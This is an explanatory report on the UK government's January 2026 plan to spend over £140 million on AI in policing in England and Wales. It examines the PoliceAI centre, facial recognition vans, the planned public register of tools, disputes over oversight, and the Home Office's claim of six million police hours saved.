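# The UK's £140 million plan for AI in policing, announced in January 2026

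## What was announced on 26 January 2026

On 26 January 2026 Shabana Mahmood, the Home Secretary (the British minister responsible for policing), published a plan to reorganise the police of England and Wales. As part of the plan, the government promised over £140 million for AI and related technology, including a national centre to test AI tools and help police forces adopt them, 40 more vans with facial recognition cameras, a national facial recognition system, and software to take over paperwork and some contact with the public.

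The Home Office, Mahmood's department, set out the plan in a white paper, *From local to national* (2026). A white paper describes the policies and laws a government intends to introduce, but doesn't itself change the law. Parliament has to legislate before much of the reorganisation can happen, but the government could start spending on AI straight away.

### How the police are organised

England and Wales have 43 territorial police forces, each with its own chief constable (in London, a commissioner), headquarters, support staff and computer systems. They vary greatly in size. In March 2025 Warwickshire had 1,141 officers and Greater Manchester had 8,156. The Metropolitan Police, which covers most of London, is far bigger than either.

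Local and national politicians both oversee chief constables. Since November 2012, voters in most areas have elected a police and crime commissioner (PCC), who sets the force's budget and priorities and can appoint or dismiss the chief constable. In some areas a mayor does this job. The Home Secretary answers to Parliament for policing as a whole, sets national priorities and hands out grants. Neither she nor a PCC may tell a chief constable how to run an investigation, because of operational independence, the principle that chief constables, not ministers, decide how to carry out policing. The principle rests on the Police Reform and Social Responsibility Act 2011, which leaves each force under the direction and control of its chief constable.

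Chief officers' operational independence extends to software. The Home Office's June 2026 factsheet, *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)*, confirms that each chief officer decides when and how to use AI. Forces also buy their own AI tools. According to a ministerial answer to Parliament, available on Parallel Parliament's *National Crime Agency and Police* page, the Home Office keeps no central record of the contracts or suppliers involved. Mahmood can therefore pay for an AI tool, have it tested and recommend it, but under the present arrangements each of the 43 chiefs decides whether to use it.

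The white paper would shift that balance somewhat. A new national body would gain the power to set mandatory standards for police data and technology, and the Home Secretary would regain the power to dismiss a failing chief constable. The Home Office promises to protect operational independence by rewriting the Policing Protocol, which describes who is responsible for what. The law reform charity JUSTICE doubts that this will offer much protection. Its *Policing White Paper* (2026) points out that officers need only "have regard to" the Protocol, and that a Home Secretary can revise it alone.

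The AI money is for the 43 forces of England and Wales. The plan does not cover Scotland and Northern Ireland, where policing is devolved to their own governments. Mahmood told the House of Commons that her proposed national force would be UK-wide, according to Hansard's record of that day's debate, *Police Reform White Paper* (2026). But it would operate in Scotland and Northern Ireland only with the agreement of the responsible authority there, which is already the rule for national agencies. Policing is not devolved in Wales, so its four forces are part of the reorganisation. Their future boundaries were still undecided in November, according to Mansfield's *Future of Wales’s four police forces unclear under Home Office overhaul* (2026).

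### The reorganisation and its timetable

The largest proposal is a National Police Service (NPS). It would absorb the National Police Chiefs' Council (through which chief constables coordinate their work), the College of Policing (which sets professional standards), the National Crime Agency and Counter Terrorism Policing. At first it would set standards, run shared computer systems and a forensics service, and buy equipment for all 43 forces, which now buy it separately. The Home Office expects it to take on counter-terrorism and organised crime early in the next Parliament. An operationally independent National Police Commissioner would lead the service.

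Below the NPS, the government wants far fewer forces, with a first merger in this Parliament and the rest by the end of the next. It asked Lord Hogan-Howe, a former Metropolitan Police Commissioner, to work out how many forces there should be. According to the white paper, his report was due in summer 2026. Smaller local policing areas inside the merged forces would handle emergency calls and neighbourhood work. The government would abolish PCCs when their terms end in May 2028 and transfer their powers to mayors or, where there is no suitable mayor, to boards of local council leaders. The Independent's *AI and facial recognition to be rolled out* gives 2034 as the end of the whole programme.

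This timetable has already slipped. Andy Burnham became Prime Minister during the year and made the transfer of power to local government a priority. Mahmood told the Home Affairs Committee on 15 September that she had asked Hogan-Howe to retest his evidence against the new policy, and that officials were still drafting a police reform Bill (*Oral evidence*, 2026). By mid-November the Home Office had his report but had not published it. The policing commentator Shaw wrote in *Cooke's Recipe for Police Reform* (2026) that the report was believed to recommend fewer than a dozen forces, that Burnham was thought to be lukewarm, and that there was no prospect yet of legislation for mergers. Two days later Mahmood announced about 200 "Local Police Commands" as the base of the new system. *Local Police Commands created to tackle everyday crime* (Home Office, 2026) gives no number for the merged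 forces above them.

The Home Office says it is setting up the national AI centre first because the centre needs no new legislation. The College of Policing hosts the centre until it can move into the National Police Service (NPS).

### The AI and technology commitments

The commitments in the white paper's chapter on data and technology are these:

- A National Centre for AI in Policing, PoliceAI, was to start work in spring 2026. It would test and adapt AI tools, help forces to adopt them, and keep a public register of the tools in use and the checks made on them. In its first year it would concentrate on paperwork and evidence: preparing case files for prosecutors, disclosure (reviewing material that might help the defence), CCTV analysis, crime recording, translation and transcription. The Home Office expects this to free six million police hours a year.
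- Forty new vans for live facial recognition would join the ten that the government had already supplied, and there would be a national facial recognition system.
- A new law would govern facial recognition and similar technologies, subject to a consultation that the government had opened on 4 December 2025.
- Forces would get money for software that partly automates redaction, the removal of personal details from CCTV and body-worn video before police share it.
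- All 43 forces would have access to "robotic process automation", software that performs fixed clerical steps such as combining several records of the same person. More than 25 forces had it in January.
- In contact with the public, the government would continue its pilots of AI assistance in police control rooms and of a messaging portal for victims. It would also help to spread the chatbots that a handful of forces use for non-urgent enquiries.
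- A national service would link up data now held separately by the forces, with mandatory standards for recording it and one decision-maker for national databases.

Some of these plans are much firmer than others. The announcement specifies the number of vans and their budget. The chatbots will be used more widely only "if they prove successful", and the white paper covers the national facial recognition system in half a sentence, which gives its cost but doesn't describe it.

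Police use facial recognition in three ways, all of which rely on software that scores how closely two images of faces resemble each other. The vans are for live facial recognition (LFR), in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by in real time with a watchlist, the set of face images that police are searching for. After an event, police use retrospective facial recognition to compare a stored image, such as a CCTV still, with a database of police photographs. In operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs one person with a handheld device to check who they are.

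### How the £140 million adds up

The £140 million total comes from the Home Office's news release of 26 January, *White paper sets out reforms to policing*. The white paper's technology chapter gives amounts for individual parts of the plan but no total, and those amounts add up to more than £140 million.

| Sum | Purpose | Place in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Over £140m | AI and related technology | The announced total |
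| £115m over three years | AI and automation, including PoliceAI | Counts towards it |
| Over £26m | National facial recognition system | Counts towards it, on top of the £115m |
| £11.6m | LFR capabilities and their national coordination | Apparently inside the £115m |

The three parts add up to £152.6 million. The Home Office's June factsheet counts the 40 LFR units, and a stronger national team to coordinate them, as part of the £115 million. Adding £26 million for the national facial recognition system brings its total to £141 million. The factsheet does not mention the £11.6 million, but the white paper assigns that sum to LFR equipment and its national coordination. Because these descriptions match, the £11.6 million that the white paper lists separately is very probably already included in the £115 million.

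The £115 million covers the AI centre as well as the vans, redaction software, automation and work on non-emergency calls. When the government launched the centre in June, the Home Office's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* put the centre's own share at £75 million. A police science website had attributed the whole sum to the centre in its 27 January headline, *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (2026).

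The AI package is worth £141 million over three years, an average of £47 million a year. That is about a quarter of one per cent of the provisional settlement for police forces in 2026-27, which is up to £18.3 billion. In its January release, the Home Office called the package the largest investment in police technology in history, but gave no earlier figure for comparison. The government had already put over £50 million into police AI since the 2024 election, and according to the factsheet, forces have paid for most of their AI work out of their ordinary budgets.

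### The reasons the government gives

The Home Office bases its case for reform partly on the claim that 90% of crime now has a digital element. The white paper gives the figure three times, as "nine in every ten" in Mahmood's foreword, as 90% in the summary and as "over 90%" in the first chapter. Both footnotes for it cite the National Policing Digital Strategy 2020-2030, which the police chiefs' and commissioners' associations published in 2020 to set out their own technology plans. The white paper presents the figure as a fact about crime "today", but it is at least six years old, and the paper gives no newer measurement.

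It also does not define a "digital element". An online fraud has one, and presumably a burglary filmed by a doorbell camera does too, but the two call for very different police work. More recent figures that are easier to interpret support the broad point without the 90%. Fraud made up 44% of crime in the national crime survey for the year to June 2025, and about 20,000 phones, computers and other devices were waiting for forensic examination.

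Falling confidence in the police is another stated reason. According to the Office for National Statistics, the share of people with confidence in their local police fell from 79% in 2015/16 to 67% in 2024/25. Trust in the police, which is measured separately, fell from 80% to 71%. There is little reason to doubt the decline, but it is a weak argument for AI. The white paper links falling confidence to officers disappearing from the streets. In 2024/25, 54% of people said they never saw police on foot patrol in their area, up from 25% in 2010/11. AI would help here only if it freed officers' time and chiefs used that time for patrols. Facial recognition might also directly raise or lower confidence.

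The argument most relevant to the AI funding is that technology varies between forces. Each force chooses and buys its own systems, many of which cannot exchange data, and a national change may need the agreement of 86 people by the Home Office's count (43 chief constables and the 43 PCCs or their equivalents). The white paper does not measure this variation systematically, but it gives examples. More than 25 of the 43 forces had clerical automation, while only a handful had chatbots. A single centre that tests each tool once for all forces is a sensible response, even if the force mergers never happen. The 43 forces would still decide separately whether to use the tool.

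### "The biggest reform in 200 years"

Ministers have repeated this claim since January, in several versions. Mahmood's foreword calls the reforms "the most significant modernisation in nearly 200 years". The Home Office release describes them as the largest since the police were founded two centuries ago. The most precise version, in the white paper's chapter on structure, directly follows the proposal for a National Police Service and concerns "the way policing is organised". None of these versions is based on AI. A newspaper reader could easily miss this, because The Independent put AI and facial recognition in its headline and described the technology measures as part of the biggest overhaul in 200 years.

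The 200 years start with Sir Robert Peel, the Home Secretary who created the Metropolitan Police in 1829. Mahmood opened her Commons statement with a line from a speech he made in 1828. In the same statement, she told MPs that policing "was last fundamentally reformed over 60 years ago", so by her account there has been a fundamental reform since Peel. She also said the 43 forces had hardly changed since the Police Act 1964. The mergers that followed the Act cut the number of forces from well over a hundred to fewer than fifty, and local government changes in the 1970s brought it to 43. Going from 43 to a dozen or so would be a proportionally deeper cut, but the same kind of reform.

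The Police Reform and Social Responsibility Act 2011 replaced the committees that had overseen the police with elected commissioners but kept the existing force areas. The white paper would reverse that change less than sixteen years after the first commissioners took office.

Mahmood's plan would therefore redraw the policing map that dates from the 1960s and 70s, undo the oversight system of 2011, and add a national police force, the NPS, for which neither Act is a precedent. If Parliament passed all of it, "the biggest reform since 1964" would be easy to defend. Whether it would also be a bigger reform than that of 1964 depends mostly on how much weight one gives to the NPS, part of which already exists in the National Crime Agency. Sir Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police Commissioner, strongly supports the plan, but a 6 November headline on his force's website uses the more modest phrase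 "biggest overhaul in 50 years" (Metropolitan Police, *Commissioner to warn policing is heading for failure without biggest overhaul*, 2026). As of December 2026, no police reform Bill is before Parliament, so all these comparisons are between a proposal and Acts that took effect.

### First reactions

Most of the early argument was about mergers and central power, and the AI money drew less opposition. Gavin Stephens, who chairs the National Police Chiefs' Council, called the overhaul long overdue and told The Independent and other journalists that promising technology stalls because the system has too many decision-makers. Emily Spurrell, who chairs the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, called the concentration of power in the Home Secretary and a national commissioner "constitutionally alien". In the Commons, the Conservative shadow home secretary, Chris Philp, opposed compulsory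 mergers but said his party fully supported the rollout of AI and live facial recognition, which he credited to the previous government. The Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked for safeguards to stop biased software from wrongly criminalising people from ethnic minorities. Another Conservative, David Davis, pressed Mahmood harder on the technology. According to Hansard, he asked what error rate she would accept, whether people the software misidentified would get compensation, and whether she would put the reforms into primary legislation. He cited the Post Office scandal, in which courts had believed a faulty computer system over the people it incriminated. Mahmood replied that the government was consulting on safeguards. Ruth Ehrlich, interim director of external relations at the civil liberties group Liberty, said in Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans*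 (2026) that expanding surveillance while the consultation was still open undermined public trust, and that police had already wrongly put children on watchlists.

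## PoliceAI, the national centre for police AI

The Home Office wants PoliceAI to test and adapt AI tools once for all 43 forces, which now do this work separately or not at all. The centre gets £75 million, more than half of the plan's funding. It has no power to make a force use a tool or give one up.

### The design

In the white paper, the Home Office gave the centre three functions. An AI lab would build, test and "assure" tools. Assuring a tool means gathering evidence that it is accurate and safe enough for its purpose. An "enablement" team would help forces adopt the tools that work. A third team, for strategy, oversight and coordination, would explain police AI to the public and keep the register of tools in use.

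By June, the Home Office's factsheet gave more detail about the lab's work. Its staff will mostly measure how well commercial products and openly available models perform on British police work. They can then tune a model, build an easier interface for it or write a guide to prompting it. Forces will be able to try models in a "sandbox", a test environment separate from their live systems. The lab will build a new model from scratch only in exceptional cases, where policing has a need that no existing model meets and the cost is clearly worth it.

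The same factsheet lists what PoliceAI will not do. It won't run the AI that officers use day to day, because forces or existing national services will host it. The Police Digital Service, which handles information security for policing nationally, will keep checking tools for security weaknesses. PoliceAI also won't make ethical judgements about whether police should use a particular tool, a decision that stays with chief constables.

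### The launch

Staff began setting up the centre in April 2026, and the government formally launched it on 10 June. It grew out of the AI team of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC). According to the NPCC's *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* (2026), the centre has about 50 employees with a mix of police experience and AI expertise. The interim director, Alex Murray, previously led the NPCC's work on AI and has been a director at the National Crime Agency and a temporary chief constable.

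In July the College of Policing, which hosts the centre, advertised for a permanent director on a three-year contract. *Director of PoliceAI* (College of Policing, 2026), the information pack for candidates, lists a salary of £174,000 a year plus up to 10% for meeting performance objectives, and schedules the final interviews for 22 and 29 September. The director reports to the College's chief executive, Sir Andy Marsh. Home Office ministers also have strong influence over the centre, which they fund through a grant agreement that sets its objectives each year in line with the Home Secretary's priorities. The interview panel consists of Marsh and a Home Office director.

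Most of the first year's work concerns evidence and paperwork. In up to ten forces, PoliceAI is to run large pilots of tools that sort and summarise digital evidence and help with disclosure. It is also working on software that identifies and categorises child sexual abuse images, so that officers have to look at fewer of them, and on tools that search CCTV quickly. Another £1 million goes to tackling tool theft and shop theft. One idea is to link police records with the databases where tradespeople register their tools, so that officers can return recovered tools quickly. Another is to search resale sites for stolen goods.

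At the launch, the policing minister, Sarah Jones, also announced that PoliceAI will run a centre of expertise for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, with Microsoft and Kent Police (*Policing minister on the launch of PoliceAI*). She linked the centre to an incident in the West Midlands, where the police force had relied on AI output about a football match that never took place.

The Home Office has scaled back its first-year plans for translation and transcription. In January it listed them alongside case files and CCTV as work that would save officers' time. In June it promised only to pilot them, with a wider rollout "in future years".

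### The threat hub

PoliceAI also contains a Policing AI Threat Hub, which deals with criminals' use of AI. The hub appears in the police's January announcement but not in the white paper's list of the centre's functions.

The hub has a coordinating role, and local forces still carry out investigations. Its job is to write guidance, improve training and get forces to record AI-enabled crime more consistently. One of its first subjects is deepfakes (AI-generated images, audio or video that pass for real), particularly intimate images of people who did not consent to them. Since May 2026 it has been illegal to create or supply a tool that generates such images, so officers now have to investigate the makers of the software as well as its users.

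Jones said that police had started to see deepfakes supporting false alibis and delaying investigations. The hub is to supply forces with detection tools already benchmarked against known examples. Benchmarking matters because a detector that misses a fake may let a false alibi stand, while one that flags a genuine video may discredit an innocent person's alibi.

### £115 million or £75 million

The police were probably speaking loosely in January when they advertised a £115 million centre, so the £75 million is probably not a £40 million cut. The white paper says only that the £115 million "will include" creating the centre. Its executive summary is easier to misread because it introduces the centre and the money in one sentence.

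No minister seems to have explained the difference directly. The closest official account is the June factsheet, which lists what else the £115 million pays for. Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026) gives the lower figure and doesn't mention the £115 million in the website's earlier headline. A written parliamentary answer from the Home Office, given after the government had established the centre, again describes PoliceAI as backed by £115 million (Parallel Parliament, *Police*).

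If the centre gets £75 million, £40 million remains for everything else. That includes £11.6 million for live facial recognition and probably the £16.5 million that ministers announced in June for AI in the police's dealings with the public. That would leave about £12 million for redaction and automation.

Jones called the £75 million a minimum. She said the government had committed all three years' funding at the outset because slow access to money had held back earlier national police projects. It comes to £25 million a year, which has to cover the centre's staff and testing as well as any help with forces' costs. If PoliceAI gave all of it to forces, each would get less than £600,000 a year on average. *Police.AI*, an early commentary from the defence and security think tank RUSI, warned that cost-effective delivery "requires more than a new name".

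### From a local trial to all 43 forces

Suppose that one force has been trying out software that transcribes interviews, and thinks other forces should have it.

The force has to test the tool first, and how thoroughly depends on the risk. The College of Policing advises forces to consider an outside evaluator, such as a local university, for higher-risk tools that have had little testing. It says a tool being considered for national use "will almost certainly need independent evaluation". The Home Office, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's office and the College all have funds for this.

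PoliceAI's lab then examines the tool. Jones argued that most AI products rely on the same small set of underlying models, so it would be pointless for every force to check those models separately for accuracy and bias. Central checks do avoid that duplication, but two products built on the same model can behave differently because their makers give them different instructions and settings. A product that does well in a laboratory can also mislead a tired officer who doesn't check its output, so the tool also needs trials in working forces. Pilots of the evidence tools run in up to ten forces during the 2026-27 financial year, alongside technical assessments of how well the AI performs.

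If the results are good, the enablement team takes over. It works with BlueLight Commercial, which handles purchasing for the police nationally, to negotiate a better price than a single force could get. PoliceAI can pay part of a force's costs for licences, training and reorganising its work around the tool. It can also put forces in touch with academics and supply guidance.

Each chief constable then decides whether to adopt the tool. If a force adopts it, the College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring* guidance tells the force to decide how closely people must supervise the tool, how staff will check its quality, what happens if it fails and how users can raise concerns. For high-risk uses, the force should also get expert legal advice.

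This last stage has been slow, even with subsidies. The Home Office started helping forces to adopt AI redaction in 2024 and had supported 26 by June 2026. Its programme for clerical automation began in 2023-24 and has reached 27 forces. PoliceAI plans to take the evidence tools from pilots to every force during 2027, which is much faster than either programme.

### Advice, not permission

The white paper, the factsheet and the launch documents do not require chief constables to wait for PoliceAI's approval before buying a tool, or to drop one that does badly in the lab. The police said in January that tools meeting the centre's strict standards would become available to all forces. In a written answer in February, Jones (2026, *Law and Order*) described the Home Office's role as helping chief constables make ethical decisions about AI openly and on good evidence.

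Chief constables must obey the law, including the Equality Act 2010 and the Data Protection Act 2018, but beyond that they mostly have guidance. The NPCC's Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence in Policing sets out broad principles, such as fairness, transparency and explainability (being able to say how a system reached its result). The NPCC has also published a Responsible AI Checklist for project teams and a "Problem Book" of policing problems where it thinks AI can safely help most. The College of Policing's *Building AI-enabled tools and systems* (2025) covers the practical work of choosing and testing a tool, and states that it introduces no new obligations.

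Some forces seem to ignore the advice they already have. William Webster, the official who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, said his office had found "no evidence" of forces following the national decision-making model for buying new technology. He also said forces were acquiring powerful tools without fully understanding what they could do. Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, reported both remarks in August in its article *England and Wales*.

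PoliceAI will still have more influence than its formal position suggests. Most small forces will presumably prefer a tested product, at a national price and with help towards the licence, to paying for their own evaluation of an unknown one. The rules could also become mandatory if Parliament creates the National Police Service, since PoliceAI would then belong to a body that can set binding standards.

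### The public register

At present, nobody outside the police can look up which AI tools a given force uses, and the Home Office has no complete list either. The register is meant to fill this gap. Each entry should explain what a tool does, why the force uses it, what risks the force has identified and how it reduces them. According to the white paper, the register will also describe what forces did to make sure a tool was reliable before using it in operations.

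PoliceAI is building the register with CENTRIC, a security research centre at Sheffield Hallam University. CENTRIC had surveyed more than 10,000 people about police AI. The university's *National consultation reveals public support for AI in policing* (2025) reports that over 60% supported its use, and that the public wanted more oversight and accountability.

In its launch announcement the Home Office promised a first version "by the autumn". None seems to have appeared by 5 December 2026.

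The register's usefulness will depend partly on how much forces may leave out. In June the Home Office was still working out a disclosure policy with police leaders, and expected it to follow the exemptions in freedom of information law. Statewatch pointed out that forces could then withhold information to protect investigations, commercial interests or national security. Some secrecy is reasonable, since describing how a covert tool works could help the people it targets. The commercial exemption is more troubling, because a supplier might use it to hide poor test results.

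It is also unclear whether forces have to complete the register. On 9 June the Home Office said it "expects" all chief constables to do so and "will act" if they don't. The next day, Jones said that all forces "will need to complete this registry and keep it updated". Statewatch took the Home Office's wording to mean that the register would not be compulsory. That is probably right in law, as neither statement refers to a legal duty. Ministers could still put pressure on a chief who refused, for instance by attaching conditions to grants.

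The government already runs a register of algorithms under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Since 2024 it has required its departments to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public. Each record covers the tool's owner, purpose, data and risks, and the part that people play in its decisions. Police forces may publish records there but don't have to. The police register would cover similar ground, and it could be broader, because the Home Office says the register will describe each AI tool in use. That would include an internal transcription tool, for example, which might fall outside the government's register.

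Until it appears, the best public overview comes from academics. PROBabLE Futures, a research project on AI in criminal justice led from Northumbria University, found 70 uses of AI by police, prosecutors, prisons and probation in England and Wales. According to Statewatch, at least 27 of the tools were in active use and another 27 had been through trials. For the rest, the researchers found only evidence of experiments or could not tell how the tools were used. About 40% of the tools used generative AI for at least one task. The true number of uses is very likely higher, since the researchers could count only those they found.

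### Promoter and examiner

PoliceAI has to speed up the use of AI in policing and judge whether the AI is good enough. The College's candidate pack describes the director's post as "principal national spokesperson and advocate for responsible AI in policing", and makes the director responsible for testing and assurance. Marsh, the director's future boss, has said that police need AI in their daily work "like heroin into the bloodstream", and that the centre must test tools rigorously and then "spread them like wildfire through policing".

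There are already signs of pressure on the testing. The NPCC said at the launch that pilots of a tool for preparing case files would begin later in the year "ahead of a national rollout in 2027". It announced the rollout before the trials that are supposed to show whether the tool should be adopted, so an evaluator who found that the software wasn't ready would upset a published timetable. Jones was more careful, saying that the government would "look to" expand the evidence tools after the pilots.

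Commercial aims could add to the conflict. In its June factsheet, the Home Office said PoliceAI's sole focus must be public safety and ruled out any focus on commercialising its products. A month later, the candidate pack described a director who would develop a "strategic commercial vision", get the most value out of the centre's intellectual property and find new sources of investment. This may only mean bargaining harder with suppliers on behalf of forces, which would be welcome. But if PoliceAI earned money from tools it also assesses, it would lose income when it gave one a bad result.

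Liberty wants an independent regulator with enough money and power to enforce binding rules. Its petition *Demand Limits on Police AI* also calls for compulsory independent testing before police use any AI system on the public, a ban on systems that prove unsafe or discriminatory, and a right for people to know about and challenge decisions that AI has influenced. Liberty says elsewhere that voluntary oversight is failing and that forces are "marking their own homework". The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC) had used almost the same phrase in December 2025, when it responded to a report on facial recognition by calling for independent assessment before police deploy such technologies. In June, however, the APCC's two leads on AI welcomed the launch of PoliceAI.

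Others have proposed different versions of an outside check:

- JUSTICE's *AI in policing* recommends an independent central body that would set mandatory standards in statutory codes, as the Forensic Science Regulator does for forensic science. It would also help forces to test tools against those standards and would include a citizens' panel.
- PROBabLE Futures' *Government consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) would match the rules to the risk. Only high-risk uses would need permission from an independent regulator beforehand, and police would have to use technology that had already been certified.
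- In June the same project made 26 recommendations, some of them to PoliceAI itself. Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* reports that they include independent national evaluation of AI tools other than facial recognition.

Daragh Murray, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, told the New Statesman (2026) that without legislation the police effectively set their own standards and end up "testing AI tools on the public".

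Ministers have not agreed to a general regulator for police AI, and the oversight body they plan for facial recognition and similar technologies would apparently not cover most of the paperwork tools that PoliceAI is starting with. They offer independent testing for those tools instead, and the Home Office promised at the launch that it would check AI models for accuracy and bias. Jones cited live facial recognition as the example to follow, because the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tests the software. But neither named an equivalent tester for other tools, and according to the factsheet, testing is the job of PoliceAI's own lab. Summaries are also harder to assess than face matches, which are either right or wrong, because a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still omit a fact that would have helped the defence.

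PoliceAI has responded to its critics by promising to be open about its work. Alex Murray said at the launch that this work was "rooted in transparency" and that PoliceAI would explain how its chosen tools work and how it evaluates them. It will also keep working with PROBabLE Futures, so some of its critics will advise it. (The published text of Jones's speech calls the project "Progressive Futures".) Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, defended a single accountable body as the right way to bring AI into policing responsibly.

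The 43 chief constables make the final decision on whether to use PoliceAI's tools, but this is a weak safeguard. The Home Office set up the centre partly because many forces lack the means to evaluate AI, so most chiefs will have little to rely on except PoliceAI's own assessment.

The critics are right about the conflict of interest, but that doesn't mean the government should split up the centre. People who help forces adopt a tool learn about faults that a distant regulator would miss, and experts are scarce. A cheaper remedy would be for an outside body to do the final evaluation of any tool meant for national use, and for PoliceAI to publish every result, including the failures. The College's guidance already comes close to requiring outside evaluation, and the register would be an obvious place to publish the results.

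### Local scrutiny in Cambridgeshire

Because there is no national regulator, each force has to arrange much of the outside scrutiny itself. The College of Policing's *Governance* guidance suggests that forces use ethics committees, and that a force without one could adapt another of its police and crime commissioner's independent advisory groups. Even a low-risk tool should go before a forum that is separate from the project team and can call on independent experts. Forces can consult the national Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group about high-risk tools of national significance.

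Cambridgeshire is a recent example. In September 2026, *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough* (Elworthy, 2026) reported on the force's first use of facial recognition and its defence of the operations. A week later, the force was piloting a system that lets residents report some non-emergency crimes in a conversation with an AI (Elworthy, 2026, *Cambridgeshire Police launches AI crime reporting system*). After both had begun, *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI* (Elworthy, 2026) described on 15 November a new panel of independent experts who would examine the force's AI, amid concerns about transparency, fairness and public trust.

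A local panel can ask questions that a national laboratory can't answer, such as why a facial recognition van was parked in one street and not another, or whether a resident who dislikes talking to software can still reach a person. It is poorly placed to measure accuracy, which takes test data and engineers, so it would need PoliceAI's results. If the register doesn't contain them, the panel will have to rely on what the force and its suppliers tell it. The College recommends commissioners' advisory groups for local oversight, but the commissioners are due to be abolished in May 2028 and their oversight role is due to pass to others.

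On 25 November, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology. In *New inquiry* (2026), the committee asks how the government should balance national direction against local flexibility, and what governance would keep the police's use of technology proportionate and maintain public confidence. It also notes that an earlier national project, the modernisation of the Police National Database, was abandoned because the work failed to meet acceptable standards of time, cost and quality. The committee is taking written evidence until 3 February 2027.

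## The claim that AI will free six million police hours a year

The government justifies the AI spending mainly by the police time it expects to save. In the white paper, the Home Office predicts that PoliceAI's first-year priorities "will free up 6 million policing hours each year". It equates this to the hours 3,000 full-time employees work in a year.

The claim changed slightly as people repeated it. Horton (2026), in *Government's £140 million investment signals new era of AI-enabled policing*, reported "up to" six million hours and described the 3,000 full-time equivalents as 3,000 police officers. In the Home Office's June launch announcement, Jones also spoke of "3,000 extra officers". According to Police Professional's *Government says PoliceAI could save 6 million officer hours a year* (2026), ministers now expected to free about six million hours a year by 2028, a date that the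 white paper did not give.

A full-time equivalent (FTE) isn't necessarily an officer, because forces also employ civilians to record crimes and prepare files. Saving a civilian an hour of typing frees a policing hour, but it doesn't put a constable on patrol unless the force changes who it employs.

### Where the figure comes from

The Home Office explains its method in footnote 76 of the white paper. It looked at existing AI pilots and deployments in police forces, mostly tools for redacting files or sorting them by priority, and calculated the average number of hours they saved per pound spent. It then multiplied that average by the announced spending. In the footnote it calls the result "a rough approximation of magnitude", but in the main text it writes "will free up" without qualification.

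The Home Office made the saving proportional to the budget, so that twice the money would free twice the hours, whether or not forces had that much suitable paperwork. It could instead have counted the hours that forces spend on tasks such as disclosure and crime recording, then estimated how much of each task software could take over and how many forces would use it. Scaling by budget is a reasonable way to get a first number, but a weak basis for a promise. The white paper doesn't name the pilots or give the hours saved per pound or the exact sum of money used in the calculation, so outsiders can't check the result.

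### What the figure implies

The Home Office hasn't published the calculations below, which are simple arithmetic on official figures.

Six million hours divided among 3,000 people is 2,000 hours each, or a 40-hour week for 50 weeks. In footnote 77, which concerns redaction, the Home Office assumes that an officer works 20 shifts of 7.5 hours a month, or 1,800 hours a year. At that rate, six million hours would equal about 3,333 officers, so the 3,000 figure is slightly low, probably because of rounding.

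England and Wales had the equivalent of 145,550 full-time police officers in September 2025, down from 146,868 a year earlier, according to Westminster Brief's *Police officer numbers*, which reproduces Jones's answer to MPs. The promised gain is about 2% of that total. Shared equally, it would save each officer 41 hours a year, or about ten minutes per shift. For comparison, the equivalent of 3,165 officers are on long-term sick leave, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Transparent police finances and performance must replace govt's 'light touch' oversight*, a summary of a January 2026 report by the MPs who examine public spending.

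The cost per hour depends on how much of the money one counts and how soon the savings arrive:

| Spending counted | Cost per hour if forces save six million hours in each of three years | Cost per hour if the whole sum buys one year's saving |
|---|---|---|
| £75m (PoliceAI) | £4.17 | £12.50 |
| £115m (AI and automation) | £6.39 | £19.17 |
| £141m (whole package) | £7.83 | £23.50 |

The £115 million row reflects the most natural reading of the white paper. The row's lower figure of about £6.40 an hour is too optimistic for the three years of funding, because PoliceAI is still piloting its evidence tools in the first year. If forces saved no hours in the first year, three million in the second and six million in the third, each hour would cost about £12.80. The cost per hour would fall if the tools kept saving time after the funding ended, although forces would then have to pay for the licences.

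Even a cost of £19 per hour saved might be acceptable. *Police productivity* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, cites a Home Office estimate that redaction software could save 11,000 working days a month, worth about £1.7 million. That values an hour of police time at roughly £20.60. At that rate, two million hours a year for three years would be worth slightly more than £115 million. The government could therefore have overestimated the saving threefold and still roughly break even, provided forces put the time to good use and didn't spend much of their own money on training and new systems.

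If £115 million frees six million hours a year, PoliceAI's £75 million would free about 3.9 million at the same rate, or just under 2,000 FTE. This lower figure doesn't show that the estimate fell by a third between January and June, because the other £40 million also pays for redaction and clerical automation, which save time too. Redaction was one of the main sources of the Home Office's average. Ministers didn't lower the claim either, since Jones was still using the 3,000 figure at the launch.

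A better reason to question the £115 million as a multiplier is that it very probably includes £11.6 million for live facial recognition, which is meant to find wanted people, not to shorten paperwork. If the Home Office applied its average to the full sum, about 600,000 of the six million hours come from the facial recognition money.

### Why it could be too high or too low

The pilots behind the average probably saved more time than a typical force would, because forces that volunteer for a trial tend to be keen on the tool, and a project that fails early may never produce a figure for hours saved. The College of Policing also worked with 20 forces in 2024 and found that many had no system for recording the effects of new productivity measures, according to the National Audit Office. Of the 329 entries in the College's national collection of promising practices in September 2025, 175 were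 still "untested".

Estimates of time saved can also easily include hours that nobody would have worked. The Home Office's launch announcement describes a kidnapping case in which AI went through 800 hours of footage in three hours, leading to an early guilty plea. This saved 797 hours only if detectives would otherwise have watched all the footage. If they would have watched 50 hours and missed the crucial clip, the software improved the investigation and saved 47 hours. It may also have created work, because somebody has to follow up the new leads.

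An officer who signs off an AI summary also has to spend time checking it against the evidence, and a trial that times only the first draft won't count that time. The remaining savings may be too small to use. Ten minutes saved per shift isn't enough for a foot patrol, but a detective who saves two days on a large fraud file can start another case. Six million hours could therefore be worth a lot or very little, depending on who saves them and in what amounts.

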